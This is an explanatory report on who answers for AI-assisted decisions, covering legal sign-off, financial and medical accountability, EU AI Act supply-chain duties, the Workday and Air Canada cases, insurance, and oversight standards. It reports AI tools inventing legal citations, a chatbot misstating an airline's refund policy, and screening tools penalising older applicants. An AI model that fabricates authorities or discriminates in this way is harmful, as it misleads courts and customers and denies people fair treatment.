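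A New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, shows how badly sign-off can fail. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next reply brief. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client because he had failed in a duty that only he could carry out, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. According to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* (2026), she found that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had deterred him.

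Most penalties are lighter. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found fines in about 19% of incidents, and most of the 51 American fines were below $5,000. Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer five hours, worth $1,500 to her, and she expects a $5,000 fine if she is caught. On those figures alone, checking makes financial sense only if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the brief contains a false citation and someone notices it.

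A lawyer who signs a brief may lose much more than the fine. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who resigned over a brief with fabricated quotations, and a large firm that paid over $55,000 towards its opponents' legal fees. But a lawyer who trusts the tool will think an error so unlikely that no penalty is large enough to make her check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

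Courts also have to deal with signers who had little time to check. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. It seems fair to hold him to the duty without punishing him for how his colleagues organised the work, although a lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it can also refuse to file it.

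### What a rising count can show

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

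The total rises with each new case, even when new cases arrive more slowly. Legal Reader counted 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if new cases peaked in the first quarter.

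The database shows that the problem persists after three years of publicity, and it gives a minimum for the number of cases that courts have noticed. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 1% contain an invented case. If they file 100,000 the next year and 0.3% do, the count triples from 100 to 300 even though the rate falls by 70%. AI use is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The count also rises when judges look harder or more people send cases to the database, and it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to draw filings at random and check every citation.

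Many of the cases provide no evidence about professional sign-off. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, of which 64% involved people or companies without outside lawyers and 18% involved lawyers or law firms. People who represent themselves have no professional licence to lose and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

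### Knight Capital and the chief executive's certificate

Trading firms send orders too fast for anyone to sign each one. The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, instead combines automatic limits with a yearly signature. Before orders reach an exchange, a broker must block any that would exceed its preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the firm has reviewed these controls and that they comply with the rule.

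Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had installed new software in late July on the servers that routed its customers' orders, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody reviewed the installation. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the code. When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

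In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with more than $6 billion in unintended positions.

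The SEC fined the firm $12 million and charged no individual. One of the failings it found was that the chief executive's annual certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

A capital limit that worked would have stopped the server, but a properly worded certificate would not have. The certificate is useful only if having to sign it makes the chief executive pay for such limits and have them tested. He can't inspect the code himself, so he depends on what his staff report, but he can stop the firm trading until the tests are finished, which the technician who installed the software probably could not do.

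### Senior managers in the UK

British regulators settle in advance which executive answers for which part of a firm. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking found that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine or ban her.

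The terms were the result of bargaining. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that requirement before it took effect, so regulators now have to prove that a manager did not take such steps.

The regime has already produced a penalty for a failed computer project. In 2018 TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. He was at fault for accepting weak evidence from the people who could examine the software line by line, which he was not expected to do himself. An executive can insist on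 stronger evidence even for a system she does not understand in detail.

It is less clear what evidence a manager should demand for an AI system whose errors nobody can list in advance. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what it expects of senior managers when AI harms consumers.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor who uses an AI recommendation normally remains responsible for the treatment. American malpractice cases mainly test whether she met the standard of care, which is what competent doctors would have done in her position. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in a 2019 *JAMA* article that this test encourages caution. A doctor who gives standard treatment is generally not liable, even if she rejected better advice from the AI, but she risks liability if she follows unusual advice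 and harms the patient.

A doctor's response to AI advice may affect how jurors judge her. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor whose patient had been harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted AI advice to give standard care. Rejecting AI advice to depart from standard care did not help her in the same way.

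In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every warning, including the false ones. If she does, the hospital loses the independent judgement that her signature was supposed to guarantee.

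Some regulators have begun to allow automated decisions without a person signing off on each one. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a clinician approving each renewal. The pilot excludes painkillers and medicines for attention deficit disorder, among other drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance for the system.

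If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%, assuming that the doctors missed nothing and that later patients were similar. At 1.2%, the system would make 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. That may be acceptable for low-risk medicines, especially if patients would otherwise go without them. Insurance settles only who pays for an error. The system has no licence that the state could revoke, so the state has to be willing to end the company's permission, and someone at the company has to be able to explain a wrong renewal.

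### Does signing make people more careful?

The professions meet the three conditions to different degrees.

| Signer | Power to refuse | Ability to check | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel contributor | Can decline to submit the code | Good for small changes | Maintainers, by refusing further work |
| User of a commercial coding tool | Depends on the employer | Poor when an agent changes a lot of code | Mainly the employer |
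| Lawyer | Can decline to file | Good for citations | Courts and professional bodies |
| Financial executive | Can halt the activity | Indirect, through tests and reports | Financial regulators |
| Doctor | Can choose another treatment | Can examine the patient, but rarely the model | Courts and licensing boards |

Lawyers best meet the three conditions, but some still file briefs they have not read, particularly when they trust the tool. Meeting all three conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will check. These cases do not prove that sign-off fails, since nobody has counted the lawyers who check their citations because they have to sign.

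Some evidence, including the laboratory experiments on automation bias, suggests that people take more care when they are answerable for a decision. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of firms surveyed said the Senior Managers Regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the firms were answering their own regulator and reporting opinions rather than errors.

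Signing may matter less than the consequences attached to it. A well-known 2012 paper in *PNAS* claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the original team and other researchers reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after evidence emerged that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated. These studies concern only where people sign, but the failed replication is a reason not to expect much from adding another signature box.

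The claim that sign-off merely supplies someone to blame is most plausible for the coding-tool user. Her responsibility under the contract stays the same when an agent writes ten times as much code, although she can check a smaller share of it. The claim is much less plausible for a chief executive, who can buy better controls or delay a launch. An organisation that wants sign-off to make people careful, not just to assign blame, should therefore get the signature of someone who can stop the release, and show her the test results before she signs.

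## Dividing legal duties and liability along the supply chain

A signature ties a decision to one person, but several companies may have shaped the system that person relied on. Imagine a retailer in Lyon that receives 4,000 applications for 60 warehouse jobs and uses a software vendor's screening tool to score them from 0 to 100. The vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model trained by a third company. A qualified 56-year-old woman scores 31 and is automatically rejected.

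Her age lowered her score, and all three companies contributed to the outcome. The developer's model had learned to associate old qualifications with weak candidates. The vendor never tested its tool for age bias. The retailer told its recruiter to read only applications that scored 70 or more, so nobody looked at hers. This is a problem of many hands, and the law has to settle what each company should have done and who compensates her.

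### What the AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act treats tools that filter job applications as high-risk. A vendor that develops such a tool and sells it under its own name is its provider, and a retailer that uses the tool is its deployer.

Under Article 14, the vendor must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to:

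- understand what the tool can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

The vendor can build in the measures that make this possible or tell the retailer which ones to put in place. An override button is easy to provide, but helping someone interpret a score of 31 is harder because the vendor may not know which details of the application affected the underlying model's output. Automation bias also depends on the recruiter's workload, which the vendor doesn't control.

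Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and make sure any data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It also has to tell applicants that it uses the tool and keep, for at least six months, the automatic logs under its control.

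Even with all the training and authority he needs, the recruiter in Lyon could not help the rejected woman, because he never sees low-scoring applications. He can overrule a high score, but to catch wrongful rejections he would need to see at least a sample of the applications that scored low.

If the retailer has reason to think the tool may put people's rights at risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that this duty is absolute, while most of the others only require care. They also warn that regulation can reward ignorance, because a company that monitors closely collects evidence against itself. For example, a retailer that never compares rejection rates across age groups may never find a reason to suspend the tool.

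The model's developer has had separate duties since August 2025. It must document how it trained and tested the model and give vendors the information they need to build on it. Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic. The developer has to record known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot predict their effect in each customer's business, so the vendor has to find out for itself how those biases affect warehouse applicants.

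### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company in three situations, which the European Commission's *Article 25* summarises as rebranding, substantial modification and a change of purpose. The retailer could meet any of them:

1. It puts its own name on the tool, perhaps to license it to its franchisees.
2. It retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, in a way that the vendor's original assessment of the tool did not cover.
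3. It sets up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, which turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. An employee could set up the chatbot in an afternoon, and the retailer might then have to provide testing and documentation that it has no means of producing. The original supplier must help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can therefore avoid much of this duty with one sentence in its terms. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* also lets companies agree by contract to allocate the provider's obligations differently after rebranding, but it has no such clause for substantial modification.

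If the vendor adjusted the general-purpose model to read job applications, it has modified something too. The Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under Commission guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the vendor's modification would have to use more than 10²⁴. Ordinary adjustments use far less, so the vendor normally remains the provider of the tool but not of the model.

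The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. When the report was published, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain.

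Even after those dates, a company that breaches these duties pays a fine to the state, and the applicant receives nothing from it.

### Who compensates the injured person

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server, but not open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

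A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect lies in software or updates under its control. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effects of the product's ability to learn after release. If Matthias's learning lift injured someone, its maker could therefore be liable even if nobody had predicted what the lift would do. In many countries, the maker may still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

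The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove claims about products they cannot inspect. This could help the applicant if, for example, she installed the vendor's video-interview app and it wiped the family photographs from her computer.

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets.
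2. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm.
3. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The vendor can rebut each presumption with its own evidence. These rules leave the work of explaining a complex product mainly to the company that made it.

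None of this helps her claim against the vendor for the job or a year's lost wages, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, such as personal photographs.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the Commission in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would have covered deployers as well as providers, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a harm the directive would make easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal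 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

The applicant's most obvious claim is against the retailer, under employment discrimination law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to prove there was none. But she may struggle to obtain those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why, though a complete refusal to disclose information could count against the employer. The applicant may also have a claim for damages under the GDPR because nobody read her application before the retailer rejected it.

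### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants in the United States have tried to hold the software vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to the complaint described in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

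US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing supported the idea that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional work of rejecting applicants and advancing others. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and filter out those over forty, because the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in that decision.

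Chang argues that a vendor such as Workday can be liable as an employer's agent, even though employers cannot inspect its scoring rules. An agent normally works under the control of the person who appointed it, but Chang says American agency law requires only a right to control, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer keeps that right because it can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Chang adds that a vendor whose tool only makes recommendations is still an agent if recruiters almost never reject them.

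Chang's test is based on how a decision is actually made rather than on the wording of a contract. But, like the CJEU's test for credit scores in the SCHUFA case, it makes the supplier's legal position depend on its customers' practices.

Workday's current defence relies on the differences between its customers. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, a preliminary step with a low bar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 joined. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but have a discriminatory effect (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let most of the claims under California law proceed.

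On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing over age discrimination and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as its customers' agent. The applicants argue that Workday applied the same screening design across its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether that design discriminates, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

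Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are turned down anyway. It would be more useful to check whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where a feature was on. But the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, so the applicants don't have that evidence either.

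Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent. If Workday succeeds, the people who joined the age claim could sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few would probably find this worth the cost, so the ruling on group claims may matter as much as the theory of agency.

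In January 2026, other applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, under the laws on credit and background reports. They allege that it ranked them on their "likelihood of success" in reports compiled without their knowledge or consent. Suing under these laws means they do not have to prove that the vendor made the hiring decision.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The vendor in Mobley's case says that its customers made the decisions, whereas Air Canada tried to separate itself from its own chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him that Air Canada did not allow this, and he asked for a partial refund (Civil Resolution Tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

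According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took one of the airline's arguments to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as C$650.88. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal held that customers need not check one part of a site against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but had not supplied the relevant ones, as quoted by Daly (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

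The decision does not bind courts, and it applied ordinary rules about careless statements. Its reasoning is still hard to fault, because a chatbot cannot pay damages. Reed and colleagues describe a similar defence by the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority dismissed the argument.

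Moffatt also did not have to find out who built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could take that up with the supplier.

### How contracts move the cost

Companies in a supply chain usually agree in advance on who will bear losses. A disclaimer or a cap limits what the supplier owes its customer, as in the coding tool terms that Treude examined. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, and either the supplier or the customer may have to give one.

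Suppose ten applicants each win €20,000 from the retailer in Lyon. The vendor has promised to cover losses caused by its tool, but only up to a year's fees, which are €30,000. The model developer has capped its own liability to the vendor at €5,000.

| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | €200,000 | €30,000 | €170,000 | 85% |
| Vendor | €30,000 | €5,000 | €25,000 | 12.5% |
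| Model developer | €5,000 | None | €5,000 | 2.5% |

These shares reflect each company's bargaining power, not which of them could have prevented the discrimination. The applicants never agreed to the caps, so they can still claim the full amount from the retailer.

Chang accepts that contracts may redistribute the cost once the law has made the vendor liable, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. This is too optimistic where the vendor writes the terms. If a retailer has to cover any loss arising from its use of the vendor's tool, the retailer pays when an applicant wins against the vendor, and the vendor has little reason to test for bias.

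Courts sometimes refuse to enforce transfers of liability. In 2010 a US federal appeals court held that a property company could not make its architect cover the cost of breaking disability access laws, because owners who could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to comply. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI vendor that passes all its losses from discrimination claims to employers.

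Regulators can also strengthen the weaker side. When firms outsource important work, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires them to ensure that the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. The AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. However, Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about performance, because the suppliers cannot predict what the agents will do.

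### Insurance and its exclusions

A company can insure against some of the remaining cost. The retailer might already have a policy that covers discrimination claims by employees and applicants, and the vendor might have one that covers claims that its product failed. Such policies often did not mention AI, so whether they covered claims involving it depended on their general wording.

Some insurers have started to exclude claims arising from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A retailer that relies on the vendor's indemnity should therefore check whether the vendor's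 insurance would cover a claim, since a small vendor may not be able to pay it alone.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. The expected cost is €10 million a year either way, but the risk depends on whether the claims are connected:

- If the employers' claims are independent, €20 million is enough in more than 99% of years.
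- If all the employers use the same model and it fails for all of them together, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a bill of €1 billion in the other.

Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, although most never used one of the disputed features. Reed and colleagues describe the same danger in finance, where many firms depend on a few model and cloud suppliers.

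Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, sells insurance for AI agents and ties it to tests against its own standard. Because insurers have to pay for failures, they have a reason to ask for evidence that a regulator might not request, such as test results by age group. But they need records of past losses to set sensible prices, and there are few for agents. Insurance can also make a company less careful, so policies usually leave the customer to pay the first part of each claim.

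### Should responsibility follow control?

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators should allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. Regulation of professional activities has mostly assumed that one organisation has all of these. In an AI supply chain they are spread out:

| Company | What it knows | What it controls | What it could have done |
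|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Known biases in the training data | The model and its updates | Tested for common biases and shared the results |
| Vendor | How the tool calculates a score | The scoring and the default settings | Tested the scores by age before selling the tool |
| Retailer | The jobs, the applicants and whom it rejected | The cut-off and whether anyone reads low scores | Checked rejection rates and sampled low scores |

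Suppliers may withhold knowledge from the retailer or lack it themselves. A risk may also arise only when two companies' choices combine. Suppose younger applicants' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the tool scores equally good older applicants five points lower. With a cut-off of 50, 84% of the younger group and 69% of the older group pass, so the older group's pass rate is 82% of the younger group's. With the retailer's cut-off of 70, the pass rates are 15.9% and 6.7%, and the ratio falls to 42%.

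US agencies use a rule of thumb for race and sex discrimination that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The vendor could have tested the tool at a cut-off of 50 and found that it just passed, while the retailer chose 70 only to save its recruiter time. Only someone who knew both the five-point penalty and the cut-off could have found the problem in advance. This supports Reed and colleagues' call for suppliers, customers and regulators to exchange much more information.

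They also suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That is a workable starting point, but a system can meet this standard and still cause a harm specific to shared tools. If one prejudiced recruiter turns a woman down, she can apply elsewhere, to a different recruiter. If most employers in her area use the same tool, she gets the same five-point penalty each time, even if the tool is less biased than the average recruiter.

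If responsibility were divided by these criteria, an injured person would have to identify every company in the chain and prove what each knew, and each could blame the others. Reed and colleagues therefore keep the deployer primarily responsible, because it controls the setting in which the AI acts for it. This conclusion suits Microsoft, which funded the research and supplies AI to deployers, but the researchers' proposal to extend regulation to suppliers does not.

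A single responsible party is also easier to supervise and cannot excuse itself by blaming its supplier. But the retailer could be a shop with 12 employees that cannot test a language model or change the vendor's terms. If it alone has to pay, it becomes an organisational version of Elish's moral crumple zone, and the vendor can sell the same flawed tool to other shops.

The two positions are compatible if the law separates what the companies owe the applicant from what they owe each other. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The Product Liability Directive already applies this rule to manufacturers of a product and its defective components. Suppose a court applied the same rule to the claims of the retailer's ten applicants, and judged the vendor 60% responsible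 and the retailer and model developer 20% each. The applicants could collect the whole €200,000 from the retailer, which could then recover €120,000 from the vendor and €40,000 from the model developer. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the other two companies would absorb its share, and the applicants would still receive the full amount.

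## Standards and outside audits

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the vendor of the screening tool in Lyon to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, but gives no figure or procedure that an inspector could use to judge whether oversight is effective. Technical standards are meant to supply that detail. Audits are meant to check whether a company does what a standard, a law or its own promises require.

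### How a legal duty becomes a standard

The European Commission left the details to CEN and CENELEC, the associations of Europe's national standards bodies. A standard for the AI Act goes through five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the subjects. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) named human oversight among them, along with record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.
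2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes a draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, known as the enquiry, and the committee works through the comments.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the parts of the Act it covers, unless they can show otherwise. The standard is still voluntary, but a provider who uses another method has to persuade the authority that it is good enough.

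The presumption matters a great deal to vendors of recruitment tools, because the Act lets them assess their own compliance before selling a tool, without requiring an outside review. In practice, the people who write the standard decide what "effective" oversight means for most such tools.

### The draft on human oversight

JTC 21 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency in one draft, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers readers to that draft in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), issued to help companies until the standards are ready. The committee has since split the draft. Part 3 became a separate project in March 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. Part 1 went out for comment in May, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*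 (2026) shows that it now covers only logging. A company that followed the Spanish reference six months later would therefore have found no guidance on human oversight there.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 now covers human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It gives no presumption of conformity until it becomes a standard and the European Commission cites it.

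The draft is much more specific than Article 14. It divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. DIN lists clauses on how quickly someone must react, on overloaded overseers and on systems where nobody could step in in time. The draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Reviewing decisions afterwards would suit the retailer in Lyon, whose recruiter needs to see a sample of the low scores. The draft also covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, and limits how much risk may remain. Without that limit, a vendor could leave most of the problem to the retailer's recruiter.

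How much risk may remain is a political question as well as a technical one, so it matters who decides. CEN's members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye. The experts they send usually need an employer who will pay for their time, which favours large companies and consultancies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in early 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten for civil society. Job applicants and benefit claimants have no organisation of their own on the committee.

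Trade unions do take part. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation (ETUC)'s project on the committee, explains that anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. This gives people a real chance to influence the text, but it comes late, because the committee has already settled the structure by then. The committee was also under pressure to finish, so it decided to set strict time limits on resolving comments.

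The pressure is understandable because lawmakers have already postponed the duties for recruitment tools to December 2027, and those duties will then apply whether or not the standard is ready. That leaves less than 16 months from the German publication of the draft for the comments, the vote, the citation and any redesign of vendors' products. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. They add that small businesses, which cannot afford a compliance department, may put off using AI because they don't know what the law requires.

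### Certifying an organisation's processes

Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside certification body checks that the organisation has assigned roles, assessed its risks, kept records and set up a way to correct problems. As a management-system standard, it applies to how the organisation runs itself, not to any one product.

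*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches each part of the Act to ways of checking compliance. For human oversight, it uses ISO/IEC 42001 to check that an organisation has defined and documented its oversight arrangements. The retailer in Lyon could pass that check with a document that accurately names the recruiter as overseer and describes his training, even though nobody read the rejected 56-year-old's application.

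A certificate of this kind is useful evidence that a company has a method for finding its mistakes, but not that the method works. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, for which JTC 21 is writing a separate quality-management standard. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) explains that the Act treats an AI system as a product, or part of one, under EU product safety law. The provider therefore has to manage the dangers its system poses to other people, while ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on the organisation's own objectives.

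### Testing whether overseers catch errors

 

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of checking oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass. With an empirical test, researchers watch overseers at work for a set time and count how many bad outputs they detect and correctly override. Langer and colleagues expect future checks to fall somewhere between the two.

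The empirical test measures the right thing, but it is hard to write into a standard. Suppose a standard required a company to show, with 95% confidence, that its overseer catches more than 80% of errors. She could pass a short test by catching all 14 of 14 planted errors, since someone who catches only 80% would do that about 4% of the time. But an overseer who catches 90% would fail this test about three times in four. For her to pass four times out of five, the test needs about 90 errors. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, as in the earlier CT scan example, she has to review 4,500 outputs. At five minutes each, testing one person would take more than nine weeks of full-time work.

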